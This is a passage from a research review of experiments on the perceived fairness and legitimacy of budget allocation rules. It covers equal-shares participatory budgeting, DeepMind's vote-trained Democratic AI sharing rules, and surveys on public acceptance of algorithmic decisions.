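In the comparison, the greedy result was always labelled A and the equal shares result B, so the labels and their positions could have influenced the ratings. Young, highly educated volunteers in one Swiss city may also care more about proportional shares than other voters do. Hänggli Fricker and colleagues report that people in four Swiss studies also perceived equal shares as fairer than the greedy rule. This makes it less likely that the labels alone explain the result, but it doesn't show that the result holds outside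 Switzerland.

### Three explanations of the same result

Cities hesitate to adopt equal shares partly because it is hard to explain. To test how much this matters, Yang and colleagues divided the students into three groups and gave each a different kind of explanation.

The mechanism group read about 100 words on how each rule works, with a diagram. The individual-results group saw a graph of how much money went to the projects each invented voter chose. It showed that the greedy rule left more voters with nothing and gave a few a great deal, while equal shares gave most voters a moderate amount. The group-results group saw pie charts comparing each district's share of the population with its share of the money, and similar charts for the categories.

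The table gives average fairness ratings before and after the explanation, on a scale from −2 (extremely unfair) to 2 (extremely fair).

| Explanation | Greedy | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | 0.11 to 0.16 | 0.54 to 1.03 |
| Individual results | Slightly negative to slightly positive | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Group results | About neutral to −0.31 | 0.64 to 0.97 |

In the mechanism group, only 49 per cent said they understood equal shares "a lot" or "a great deal", compared with 87 per cent for the greedy rule. They still rated equal shares much fairer than the greedy rule. So people can think well of a rule that is hard to follow, at least when its principle is easy to state. Someone who couldn't repeat the calculation can still understand that "everyone controls the same amount of money". The formula that LLMRule produced contains an unexplained square root and has no such principle,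 so this result gives little reason to expect residents to welcome it.

The students may have understood equal shares even less than they thought, because the description left out the Add1 completion step used in the count. The description also said that supporters split a project's cost "equally", and the appeal of that word alone could have raised the rating.

The pie charts had the opposite effect on the greedy rule, which students judged less fair once they saw how its spending compared with the population of each district. On Lazar's view of explanation, this is a success, because the charts helped people judge whether the rule treated them as it should, though officials who expect transparency to build support might consider it a failure. By showing population next to spending, the charts also invite people to expect the two to match, and a supporter of majority rule could object that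 the town never promised this.

The greedy rule fared better with the individual graph, perhaps because the accompanying statistics included the rule's main advantage, a higher average benefit per voter. A city that wanted to defend its greedy count could therefore improve the rule's ratings without changing any allocations, by publishing the graph and leaving out the pie charts. Publishing both would make it harder to raise ratings this way.

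Trust in equal shares also rose, from 0.43 to 0.92 in the mechanism group and from 0.42 to 0.88 in the group-results group. These increases are hard to interpret because the researchers changed the answer scale, which ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" before the explanation and from "not at all trustworthy" to "very trustworthy" afterwards. The fairness scale stayed the same, but no group rated the rules twice without an explanation, so extra time to think could account for part of any change. The differences between the three groups are better evidence than the rise within any one of them.

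### Receipts for a real budget

A committee in the Swiss city of Winterthur used a more personal kind of explanation when dividing real money. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes how 38 residents, chosen by lot, divided 378,901 francs among 43 of 121 cultural projects. The members held half of the virtual money in equal shares. The other half went to eight aims the committee had agreed on, such as supporting newcomers, and small groups awarded points to the projects that served each aim.

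After the count, the software produced "voting receipts" showing who had paid for each winner. For example, a travelling puppet theatre that cost 14,893 francs received 37 points from 17 individuals and 26 from the groups, and needed both to win. Members could check where their own share had gone, which they could not have learned from a list of winners or a general description of the rule.

Of the 32 members who answered a survey, 30 were satisfied or rather satisfied with their opportunities to take part in the selection. Several trusted the result without understanding how the votes were counted. One wrote, "I didn't quite understand the method", but was glad that it had somehow taken everything into account. Others found the results hard to follow and asked for better explanations of the software. The organisers had revealed the result late in the day and had little time to go through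 it.

Everyone in this field trial could see the receipts, so the trial can't show whether they increased anyone's trust. The members had also met several times, set the weights themselves and received 500 francs each, all of which could have made them well disposed. A receipt shows that a project's supporters paid for it, but not that every group received its fair share, and Yang and Scheurer acknowledge that it is debatable whether their modified rule is still proportional.

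### Explaining a defeat

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 181 Americans online and asked them to vote on three proposals, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. The announced decision always went against the participant's preference, so every participant had just lost a decision, unlike most people in the other studies.

Between voting and the decision, half of the participants saw a chart of other people, arranged by a language model's estimate of their support for the proposal. They had to open three profiles, from low, middle and high support, and could listen to those people describe relevant experiences, such as staff shortages at work. The other half went straight from voting to the decision. Separately, about half of all participants had given a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI system a week earlier.

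Among people who had not given an interview, the chart raised trust in the process by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. Willingness to comply rose by only 0.34, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Esaiasson and colleagues would predict roughly this result, since only part of a gain in perceived fairness carries over to acceptance.

Giving an interview made people feel more heard but reduced the chart's effect on trust by 0.53, to a gain of about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had put more into the process reacted more strongly when the outcome went against them. If so, the residents who did the most work, such as those who spent months developing a losing proposal, may be the hardest for a town to console.

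The chart was also misleading. The researchers selected profiles whose average support went against the participant's view, so that the displayed opinion matched the announced decision. Supporters of the higher minimum wage saw a group that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse. One participant suspected that the percentages weren't real, but decided the profiles must be genuine after hearing her own voice among them. Another, who had not seen the chart, correctly said of the process that "it's rigged".

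The deception was a legitimate way to give everyone the same experience of losing, but it means the experiment raised trust in decisions that the researchers had fixed in advance. A city could use the same display to help losers understand their neighbours or to make them accept a false count, and these measures of perceived legitimacy would look the same in either case.

### What a fictional budget can show about acceptance

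The Zurich students rated satisfaction, fairness and trustworthiness, but nobody asked whether they would accept the result. Their answers would have meant little, because the winning projects came from invented votes, no student had proposed a losing project, and none would have to live with the outcome.

A fictional budget is better suited to comparisons. If students randomly assigned to see the pie charts think less of the greedy rule than students who read how it works, the charts probably caused the difference and could plausibly affect residents similarly. The effect is much less likely to be the same size among residents. People with little to lose can more easily judge a rule by its principles, so laboratory experiments probably exaggerate how much a fair procedure matters compared with getting one's way. Hänggli Fricker and colleagues conclude that even a fair process cannot fully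 make up for a result people dislike.

Aarau sensibly relied in part on the early Zurich results when it chose its ten-point ballot and equal shares. The experiment gave the town reason to expect that residents would consider the rule fair, but not that voters whose projects lost would tolerate it.

Researchers could test that more directly without waiting for a city to hold a vote. The Zurich students' extra pay already depended on a collective vote. An experimenter could count each group's ballots under a randomly chosen rule, pay out the result, and then let the people who did badly reject it at their own expense, such as by giving up part of their fee to force a new vote.

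## Experiments in which an AI learned a sharing rule from players' votes

In some experiments, people try two rules with real money at stake and then choose between them. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used this method to directly test a rule learned by an AI system. The team, based mainly at the AI company DeepMind, trained the system to divide a shared fund in whatever way would win the most votes.

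### The game and three standard rules

Four people play together online. In each round, one "head" player receives 10 coins, and three "tail" players each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a shared fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and a "referee" divides it among the four.

If the referee always divides the fund equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin they contribute. Everyone does better if everyone contributes, but each player does even better by keeping their own coins and taking a share of what the others contribute.

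Let e(i) be player i's endowment, c(i) the player's contribution and C the group's total contribution. Let ρ(i) = c(i)/e(i) be the fraction of the endowment that the player gave, and P the sum of these fractions. The researchers compared three standard rules for the payout y(i):

- Equal division, which they call strict egalitarian: y(i) = 1.6 × C/4.
- Payment by contribution, or libertarian: y(i) = 1.6 × c(i).
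- Payment relative to endowment, or liberal egalitarian: y(i) = 1.6 × C × ρ(i)/P.

Suppose the head player gives half of 10 coins, and the three tail players, with 4 coins each, give all, half and none of theirs. Together they give 11 coins, so the fund is 11 × 1.6 = 17.6 coins.

| Player | Gives | Equal division | By contribution | Relative to endowment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 5 of 10 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
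| Tail 1 | 4 of 4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Tail 2 | 2 of 4 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Tail 3 | 0 of 4 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |

Each rule has a weakness. Equal division pays Tail 3 as much as Tail 1. Payment by contribution favours whoever started with the most. Payment relative to endowment returns less to the head player than that player put in, which gives them little reason to contribute again. In a first experiment with 756 people, contributions fell from round to round under equal division and rose under payment by contribution. Under payment relative to endowment, poorer tail players learned to give more, but the head player did not.

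### Training on simulated votes

The researchers built their own rule in four steps:

1. They collected pilot games from about 4,000 people playing under various rules.
2. They trained neural networks to imitate these people, predicting each player's next contribution from what everyone had given and received.
3. They had the simulated players play under two rules and vote for one. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system little by little to raise a score, then changed the AI's rule to win more of these votes.
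4. They tested the result on new people, added the new games to the data, and repeated the process.

A simulated player voted for rule A over rule B with probability

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × (r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the player's payouts over ten rounds, divided by the player's endowment. If A paid someone with 4 coins per round an extra 4 coins over the whole game, that player would vote for A about 80 per cent of the time.

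The formula for predicting votes ignores what other players received. The researchers chose it because people's own relative payouts best predicted their votes in the pilot games. DeepMind (2022) describes the AI as "learning to maximise human votes", but in training it maximised predictions of self-interested votes. Training took about ten million simulated games, far too many to play with people. The researchers used people's real votes to develop the formula and to test the finished rule.

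To choose an opponent for the system, the researchers held a simulated tournament among the standard rules and blends of them, and payment relative to endowment won. They found no cycle like the one among rules A, B and C in the earlier example, so in this case the choice of which rules to compare did not decide the winner.

### How people voted

In the main tests, people played ten practice rounds with equal division and then ten rounds under each of two referees, in varying order. They then voted for the referee they wanted to play with again and played four more paid rounds.

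| Rival to the learned rule | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Equal division | 66.2% |
| Payment by contribution | 60.8% |
| Payment relative to endowment | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on rational agents | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

The AI's rule had its narrowest win against the strongest standard rule, and the result depended on how unequal the players were. The study's preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), reports the results of that contest by the tail players' endowment, along with the vote share the researchers had predicted from simulated players.

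| Coins per tail player | People's votes for the learned rule | Simulated votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.5% | 51.3% |
| 4 | 51.8% | 51.0% |
| 6 | 58.2% | 51.6% |
| 8 | 51.1% | 51.5% |
| 10 | 64.5% | 51.9% |

The published paper combines the two most unequal conditions into a single figure of 47.4 per cent and reports no reliable difference between the rules there. Its statistical test asked only whether the learned rule was ahead, so it couldn't show that the rule was behind. The simulated voters also gave no warning of this. Their support hardly varied with inequality, while people's support ranged over 21 percentage points. (The vote counts in the breakdown add up to slightly more than the published total, and would put the overall share at 53.8 per cent instead of 54.5.)

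The rule trained on rational agents came from the same process, except that the simulated players learned to maximise their own earnings instead of imitating people. When endowments were unequal, this rule paid mainly the tail players. The head player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. Even so, when tail players had 4 coins, 70 of 144 people preferred it to the rule trained on human data.

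For the last comparison, the researchers recruited 61 former players as referees, trained them for up to an hour and paid them £2 per vote. These referees responded less to contributions than the learned rule did, and gave too little to tail players who had contributed generously from small endowments. Unlike the learned rule, they could use their memory of earlier rounds, but they had practised on only three full games. The system outperformed these briefly trained amateurs, but the experiment did not test it against an experienced official.

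### The rule that training produced

The learned rule resembles payment relative to endowment, except that players who give less than about half of their endowment get almost nothing back. In the example above, Tail 2 would be close to this threshold and could lose most of the payout by contributing slightly less.

Koster and colleagues deliberately gave the system no memory, which is why they could describe the rule this simply. Each payout depends only on the current round, so a chart can show how the head player's share changes with what the head and tail players give. The rule also ignores which seat a player occupies, which satisfies Leventhal's criterion of consistency.

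An official could therefore announce the principle in advance and give a reason for it, which wasn't possible with the unexplained network discussed earlier. But the sentence only approximates the rule. A neural network calculates the exact payouts, so a player who gave 45 per cent and received very little couldn't check the amount by hand, as a resident could with equal shares.

### What the players approved

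These votes are better evidence of perceived legitimacy than ratings of an imaginary budget, because the players had experienced both rules and would be paid under one of them again. But the screen called the rules "referee A" and "referee B", and nobody told the players that an AI had designed either one. The study therefore tests whether people like the rule, not whether they accept an AI's authority to set it. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that players might have preferred human referees if they had known which referees were human.

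The players also had to work out each rule from its payouts, without an explanation. They might have voted differently if they had read that the fund would return almost nothing to anyone who gave too little.

After voting, players answered seven questions comparing the referees, including which was fairer, more transparent or predictable, better for them personally, and better for everyone. Their opinion of which referee was better for them personally was by far the strongest predictor of their vote. Judgments of fairness and transparency also predicted votes, and the researchers conclude that people voted mostly, but not exclusively, out of self-interest.

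Players rated the learned rule as more transparent or predictable than equal division. These ratings are hard to accept as they stand, since no rule is simpler than dividing by four. Players may have rated the referee they had just voted for higher on every question. The display could also have contributed, because it showed an equal split first and then the referee's changes, which made a referee who divided equally appear to do nothing. A city that asks residents about transparency just after a popular result could get similarly inflated ratings.

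The study measured players' preferences but didn't ask outvoted players whether they accepted the result, which is a harder test. The game also assigned the larger endowment at random, and people may be more willing to compensate for bad luck than for wealth differences they think others have earned. All the players were paid online workers in Britain and the United States, and the researchers recorded no personal information that would show how representative they were.

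### Majority voting as a training objective

Tail players outnumbered the head player three to one, so a rule could have won three quarters of the votes by favoring only them. The head player's protection was the ability to stop contributing, which is why the rule trained on rational agents did badly. Town residents, such as the outvoted valley residents in the earlier example, lack this protection because they can't withhold their taxes. A system trained on that town's votes could learn to neglect the valley without shrinking the budget.

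Koster and colleagues warn that their method could favour a majority over a minority. They think this matters less in their game because the disadvantaged players were the majority, and they suggest adding protections to the training objective, much as laws protect minorities. Someone would then have to decide which groups to protect and how strongly, which weakens an advantage they claim for the method, that researchers don't have to choose the system's objective.

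*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) gives a theoretical reason for concern about systems that average the preferences reported by a majority group and a minority group. Even if everyone is honest, the minority gets less influence than its share of the population. If people exaggerate strategically, the majority gets its way completely whenever the process reaches a stable result. Using the median instead of the average removes the incentive to exaggerate, but the majority then wins even when everyone is honest.

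A lottery that adopts one participant's preferences at random avoids both problems, because a minority of 25 per cent gets its way 25 per cent of the time and nobody gains by lying. The DeepMind experiment used such a lottery for its final rounds. Each referee's chance of returning equalled its share of the group's four votes, so a lone dissenter's choice had a one in four chance of returning. The training objective rewarded only the total number of votes, so it gave the dissenter no such chance. If a budget can be split, the method of equal shares gives a minority whose members agree a more dependable result than occasionally winning a lottery.

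Repeated elections don't necessarily help. In *LLM Economist* (2025), language models played workers who elected one member of their group each year to set taxes. In a group of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off. Language models' behaviour is weak evidence of how people would behave, but two people in the same position would have the same incentive.

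Koster and colleagues also deny that their results support "AI government", in which systems make policy without human intervention. They see the method as a way to develop proposals that elected representatives would adopt or reject. On that view, the players' votes are only evidence for the representatives to consider.

The group later put more emphasis on these limits. In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) review the use of neural networks to design auctions, taxes and sharing rules. They point out that researchers who train a system on preferences must still decide whom to ask and how to combine the answers. They write that training on votes offers "only a limited version of democracy" because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra and colleagues (2022) had similarly objected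 to calling something democratic merely because it involves a majority vote, and urged developers to explore how AI could support deliberation.

Tacchetti and colleagues raise the further difficulty that people who know their behaviour will train a system may change that behaviour to influence the rule. The experiment largely avoided this because the online players were unlikely to encounter the finished rule again, so they had little reason to try to influence it. Residents would have to live with their rule for years, and a well-organised group could vote strategically throughout training.

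### Learning without rival rules

The first system trained against a rival that researchers had selected. In *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), the system competed against copies of itself, so researchers didn't have to choose a rival. The first groups played two games under the same random rule. People behaved differently in each game, so the outcomes differed, and players voted for the game they preferred.

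The researchers trained a model to predict these votes from everyone's contributions and payouts, so unlike the earlier formula, it could in principle learn that people care how others fare. The researchers used the model to improve the rule, tested two copies of the new version on new groups, and repeated the cycle seven times with 1,656 people in all.

The system arrived at a rule much like the first one using about a quarter of the data, so the half-endowment threshold is less likely to have been an accident of the first training setup. The rule became harsher over successive cycles. When tail players had 8 coins and gave only 2, a head player who gave nothing received about 17 per cent of the fund after the fourth cycle and 6 per cent after the seventh. In a final test against payment relative to endowment, the new rule won 54.3 per cent of the votes, which narrowly missed the usual standard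 of statistical significance.

Balaguer and colleagues caution that the method suits only situations where people can safely live under unfinished rules. This would severely limit its use by towns. A town that divides one budget a year would need seven years to complete seven cycles, and the first year's rule would be random. The researchers suggest restricting the possible rules in advance or starting with simulated data. Either would reduce the harm but bring back some of the designers' choices that the method was meant to remove.

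### A shared pool and a rule people could understand

In the group's next experiment, reported in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025), Koster, Pîslar and colleagues trained the system to maximise the players' total earnings instead of their votes. Four players drew on a common pool that held at most 200 units. In each round, a "manager" distributed units from the pool, and players kept some and returned the rest, which grew by 40 per cent. The game ended if the pool ran out.

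The standard rules set each player's offer by the formula

offer = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (player's last return / everyone's last returns),

where R is the size of the pool. With w = 1, everyone gets the same, and the pool usually collapsed. With w = 0, offers are proportional to what players last returned, so anyone who returned nothing got nothing from then on. Under that rule, 60 per cent of games lasted all 40 rounds, but never with all four players still taking part.

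The AI's rule earned players about two and a half times as much as proportional offers and divided the earnings more equally. It was generous when the pool was full and strict when the pool was low. Players who returned too little typically lost their offers for one to five rounds, then received a generous offer that let them start again.

The system was too complicated to explain, so the researchers wrote a simple imitation of it. They kept the formula above but set w = (R/200)²², choosing the exponent by simulation. With a full pool, everyone gets the same amount. At 190 units, about a third of the pool is shared equally and the rest is shared proportionally. At 150 units, only about 0.2 per cent is shared equally.

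In the first comparison, the imitation earned players about as much as the AI's rule and left them more equal. The researchers then retrained the AI with more data. The new version earned players more than the imitation did but again left them less equal, and players clearly preferred the imitation. They rated it fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play with it again.

These ratings don't show that people prefer a simple rule for its simplicity. The researchers told players how the imitation worked but described the AI's rule only by its goal, which was for all players to make as much money as possible. Players could have been responding to the simpler rule, the fuller explanation or the more equal earnings. The explanation was also a little misleading. It said the manager would tend to give to everyone when there was "a lot" in the pool. Many players would probably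 have counted a pool three quarters full as "a lot", but at that level the rule was almost entirely proportional.

Even so, this way of using AI answers several of the philosophical objections to learned rules. Researchers can use a system to search for a good policy, work out why it succeeds, and then propose a rule that people can read, dispute and apply without the system. The people affected would still need a say in what the search should maximise, which in this case was total earnings, chosen by the researchers.

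### Evidence from outside the group

No independent team seems to have repeated the DeepMind votes with new players. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the approach to networks in which every player is also a local pool. It tests the rules in simulation, which can't show which rules people would approve.

The closest human evidence comes from *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues, 2026), an experiment without AI in which 76 groups of five played a similar game for 25 rounds. Each player received 10 units per round, and contributions to the fund were doubled. In most groups, players voted every round on whether to give the fund to those who had contributed at least the average, to those who had contributed at most the average, or to everyone equally.

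When voting was free, players mostly chose to reward contributors. They contributed 6.99 units on average, compared with 3.88 in groups that always divided the fund equally, although the gap shrank when voting cost money and more people abstained. This supports the DeepMind system's learned preference for tying payouts to contributions. The experiment did not test the system's other preference, compensating players who start with less, because everyone had the same endowment.

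In Salahshour and colleagues' experiment, players voted on the division themselves and settled on rewarding contributors. Neither they nor the DeepMind players could compare voting directly on the division with using a rule learned by an AI. A town would need that comparison before asking an AI to design its rule.

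## Survey experiments on accepting allocation by algorithm

Survey experiments can measure how knowing that an AI made a decision affects people's acceptance of it. Researchers describe a decision to hundreds of people, tell some that politicians made it and others that an AI did, and compare the two groups' ratings. The votes for DeepMind's learned rule can't measure this effect because the players didn't know that an AI had designed the rule.

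### One budget, three deciders

In April 2019, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 members of a German survey panel about the European Union's annual budget. Everyone read a text of about 250 words and saw the same pie chart of EU spending. 182 people read that EU politicians decide the budget alone, 204 read that an AI system decides it alone, and 186 read that the AI system makes suggestions for politicians to pass.

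Respondents then rated the process on five-point scales. For input legitimacy, they judged whether people like them could take part and have influence. For throughput, they judged whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. Output had two measures: whether the process would achieve the EU's goals, and whether respondents accepted, agreed with and were satisfied with the decision. The table shows how far the ratings for each arrangement fell from those for politicians alone.

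| Measure | AI alone | AI suggests, politicians pass |
|---|---|---|
| Input | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Throughput | −0.35 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Achieving goals | −0.22 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Accepting the decision | −0.35 | +0.03 (not significant) |

All three groups saw the same spending, so participants accepted the AI's budget less because an AI had decided it. When politicians made the final decision, most of the gap disappeared, except on input legitimacy. Even the politicians averaged only 1.90 out of 5 on that measure, and the AI scored lower.

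Respondents read that the AI would use all available data to deliver optimal results, but not what counted as optimal or who had chosen the criteria, so they had good reason to doubt that people like them had any influence. An AI working towards aims set by a parliament might have scored better. The respondents were also unpaid volunteers, 59 per cent of whom had a tertiary education, and they answered more than three years before ChatGPT appeared.

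Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis*, used the same approach to study how people respond to the allocation of a burden, wind turbines, rather than a budget. They surveyed 1,205 Germans in the summer of 2022, with quotas for age, gender and education. Half read that an AI proposes the sites, using technical data and data about local acceptance. The other half read that a citizens' council selects them. In both versions, officials at a public authority give the final approval.

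The citizens' council scored 0.23 points higher on input legitimacy. On throughput, the difference was 0.01 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.11, which rules out all but a small difference. There was no reliable difference on either of the two output measures. Some respondents also read a government minister's warning that energy had become a weapon in an economic conflict, but this didn't change how acceptable they found the AI.

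Lünich and colleagues stress that they compared two whole arrangements, because the council also gave citizens a visible role. Given that added difference, the gap of 0.23 is surprisingly small. One reason may be that respondents barely noticed the contrast in technology. They rated its role at about 3.6 out of 5 in the AI arrangement and about 3.2 in the council. In the EU experiment, the corresponding ratings were 4.5 for the AI alone, 4.2 for the mixed arrangement and 2.1 for politicians. The EU respondents therefore knew that the mixed process was highly automated and still thought it about as fair as the ordinary one.

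People seem to dislike the general idea of using AI in political decisions more than a specific arrangement that requires human approval. In a long-running German survey that Lünich and colleagues cite, only about 15 per cent of respondents favoured using AI in political decisions.

But human approval may protect people less than they assume. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), which examines how four language models divide social budgets for Spain and Germany, cites a finding by Fisher and colleagues that people who had interacted with a biased model shifted their own decisions about distributing public resources towards the model's bias. This happened regardless of their political party, and most didn't notice. A politician who picks from an AI's suggestions could be influenced in the same way. The public would then still trust the mixed arrangement, even though it had lost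 some of the independent judgment that made them trust it.

### When people choose the algorithm

In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) ran an online experiment in which participants chose whether a person or an algorithm would redistribute their earnings. More than 60 per cent chose the algorithm. But participants rated the decisions more favourably when a human had made them, so choosing a decider in advance is different from accepting its decision.

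Luhan says in *Ruled by robots*, the University of Portsmouth's announcement of the results, that the ratings depended mainly on people's material interests and ideals of fairness. Participants tolerated a reasonable departure from their own ideal but reacted very negatively to a division that fitted no established principle of fairness. This suggests that people would rate equal shares higher than a learned formula that follows no principle they recognise.

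Acceptance of an algorithm also depends on which human decision-maker it is compared with. People tend to see AI as more impartial than humans, and they value impartiality in allocating scarce resources, but they still tend to prefer a human decision-maker. That preference reverses when researchers remind them of human bias. An algorithm will therefore look better beside an official known for favouritism than beside a trusted teacher. In *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, Johnson and Zhang (2025) surveyed parents and compared algorithms with several ways schools already allocate scarce resources: administrative rules, lotteries, petitions from families and professional judgment. A town should likewise compare an algorithm with the method it would otherwise use. If that method is a greedy count, public opinion about AI versus politicians is little guide to which rule residents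 would accept.

King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public on use* (2026) summarises an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv. They invited American online workers to do one of two short jobs, paying $3 or $1, and 1,502 people completed the whole study. The researchers told each worker that either an algorithm or a named member of staff had judged their suitability and assigned them a job. In fact, both the decider and the result were randomised, and the work was identical.

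The workers who lost objected to both the algorithm and the human decider. One wrote, "An algorithm doesn't know me personally", while another complained that "Danielle has no idea who I am". But being assigned by the algorithm rather than a person made workers less satisfied with their assignment and led them to put less effort into the job.

Several days later, a seemingly unrelated survey asked the same people whether governments should use algorithms for decisions such as allocating food stamps, placing street lights and siting homeless shelters. Neither the algorithm nor the result it had given them detectably affected their answers. However, workers whose job had been to rate mostly positive expert comments about AI supported its use about 0.04 points more on a standardised scale than those who had rated comments about fashion. People apparently didn't connect their own treatment with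 public policy, so a city that surveys residents about AI in general could miss resentment about a particular decision.

### Getting one's way

In an online experiment, people rated an algorithm as fairer when it predicted in their favour. This effect was larger than the drop in ratings when the algorithm was described as very biased against particular demographic groups. If the same holds for budgets, ratings from the residents a rule favours will be a poor guide to its fairness, and a rule that favours most residents will get good average ratings even if it neglects the rest.

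The wind-power survey contains a similar pattern, although the researchers didn't assign anyone a win or a loss. They measured how much respondents liked wind power and estimated how ratings rose with each extra point of liking:

| Measure | Increase per point of liking wind power |
|---|---|
| Accepting the decision | 0.88 |
| Achieving goals | 0.60 |
| Throughput | 0.48 |
| Input | 0.18 |

In the same model, replacing the AI with a citizens' council raised acceptance by only 0.04 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Supporters of wind power thought the process considerably fairer than opponents did, but the two groups differed much less on whether citizens had a say. This suggests that people's views on wind power do not bias their ratings of all three kinds of legitimacy equally. Ratings of input may therefore be easier to trust, since the questions ask about something closer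 to a fact. These are correlations, however, so something else about people who like wind power could explain part of the pattern.

Fulay and colleagues, whose participants all saw a decision go against them, heard the same reasoning in follow-up interviews. One participant said of a favourable result, "they must have listened", but wouldn't have felt heard if the proposal had failed. Someone who thinks this way uses the outcome to judge whether they were heard, which is the opposite of what procedural justice researchers hope for.

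### What people would give up for openness

Almost everyone says they want transparency when a survey asks, because agreeing costs nothing. König and colleagues made it cost something in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception*. In two surveys with more than 3,000 Germans altogether, each respondent made ten choices between two algorithms, with the option of rejecting both. In the first survey, which had about 600 participants, the algorithms predicted burglaries so that the police could plan patrols. They differed in four ways:

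- Effectiveness: the algorithm correctly predicted 5, 10 or 15 of every 100 burglaries.
- Transparency: only the software company understood how it worked, or the police had some insight too, or independent experts had tested it thoroughly.
- Stakeholder involvement: the developers consulted nobody, asked stakeholders for their opinions, or asked for their consent.
- Cost: each household paid 6, 12 or 18 euros a year.

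This method, called conjoint analysis, infers from people's choices how much weight they give each feature. Respondents cared most about effectiveness. They valued giving the police insight into the algorithm about as much as predicting another 4.5 burglaries in 100, and they valued involving stakeholders less. The second survey, with 2,661 participants, added an algorithm that detects skin cancer and tested much higher success rates. Transparency was worth roughly 4 percentage points when success rates were low and more than 6 when they were high.

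The researchers conclude that people will give up transparency for small gains in effectiveness, but "small" is debatable. Suppose one algorithm predicts 10 burglaries in 100 and only its maker understands it, while another predicts 5 and the police can see how it works. By the researchers' estimates, people choosing between the two would pick the first only about 52 per cent of the time, even though it predicts twice as many burglaries. At the higher success rates, raising detection from 85 to 91 per cent would eliminate two fifths of the missed cases, and respondents valued transparency at least as much as that improvement.

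Respondents also made little distinction between kinds of openness and involvement. They valued giving the police insight into the software about as much as having independent experts test it, although the police have an interest in defending their own software. They also valued asking stakeholders for their opinions about as much as asking for their consent, even though only consent lets people refuse. A city could exploit this by offering the weaker version of each and still get most of the approval.

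The result is also difficult to apply to budget votes. People can check whether burglaries happened where the program predicted, but there is no agreed way to measure whether money for a playground went to the right place. Openness might matter more in these votes because no record of effectiveness can compensate for secrecy.

Unlike the conjoint surveys, *Algorithms in the public sector*, by Wenzelburger, König and colleagues, found that acceptance of an algorithm depended strongly on how important the problem was to people and how far they trusted the organisation using it, and much less on the algorithm's performance. The difference probably arises because the conjoint surveys put success rates side by side and kept the problem and the organisation the same, so respondents had little else to compare. Someone judging a single program may not know whether predicting 10 per cent of burglaries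 is good, but they know whether they trust the police. Even in the first conjoint survey, telling some respondents that a human expert predicts only 2.1 per cent of burglaries didn't change their choices.

### Letting people change the result

Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, studied people who received a division of goods from an algorithm instead of reading about one. Their laboratory experiment separated three features that designers often combine: standards clarity, which meant explaining the principles behind the division; outcome explanation, which showed people how the algorithm reached the result; and outcome control, which let participants change the result themselves.

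Explaining the principles alone didn't make the division seem fairer. Explaining the outcome raised perceived fairness in some cases and lowered it in others. Only outcome control, which let people rearrange the goods, improved it throughout. People who tried to do so discovered how hard it was to please everyone, and they could also correct for circumstances that the algorithm had no information about. For example, the algorithm might give a desk to the flatmate who values it most, even though the desk only fits in someone else's room. The flatmates could quickly fix that themselves, whereas from an explanation they would only learn why the mistake happened.

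The experiment can't fully separate two possible causes of the improvement. People may value having control, or they may have ended up with goods they liked better. Only the first would help a town whose residents have a right to challenge the result but rarely succeed in changing it. A few people can also renegotiate a division face to face, but thousands of residents can't each adjust a budget. An appeals panel or a vote to confirm the result would be possible at that scale, but either would give each resident much less control than the participants had.

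### Why openness helps, does nothing or does harm

These findings conflict less when we consider what participants learned. Respondents in the conjoint surveys learned only that someone could inspect the algorithm, not how it worked. Knowing that is reassuring whatever an inspection might find. Lee and colleagues' participants saw the reasoning behind their own results, which could confirm a suspicion as easily as remove it. The Zurich students' lower opinion of the greedy rule after seeing the pie charts fits this explanation.

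*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports a survey experiment on taxation, welfare and policing that varied the information people received. Information about efficiency gains raised trust in government but reduced people's sense of control, while information about the risks lowered both. An official who describes only the benefits could therefore gain trust from people who feel less able to influence what happens to them, and could lose that trust by disclosing the risks.

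Disclosing where an algorithm's data came from can make its decisions seem less legitimate. According to Lünich and colleagues, Waldman and Martin found that people regard decisions based on general data from the internet as less legitimate than decisions based on data collected for the purpose. A city that had trained a budgeting system on social media posts would therefore get better legitimacy ratings if it didn't disclose that. König and colleagues cite Grimmelikhuijsen's finding that people particularly value explanations of an algorithm's design and performance. They also cite evidence that transparency about government can reduce trust, possibly by prompting new suspicions.

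So far, the stakes explain less. Respondents valued transparency about equally in policing and in cancer detection when the success rates were the same. But both are serious matters, so the comparison can't show whether people care less about transparency when little is at stake. Lünich and colleagues' review of earlier experiments is also inconclusive. In some, people thought automated decisions were fairer than human ones in health and justice, where the consequences are large, but in others they preferred humans when the situation was risky or uncertain.

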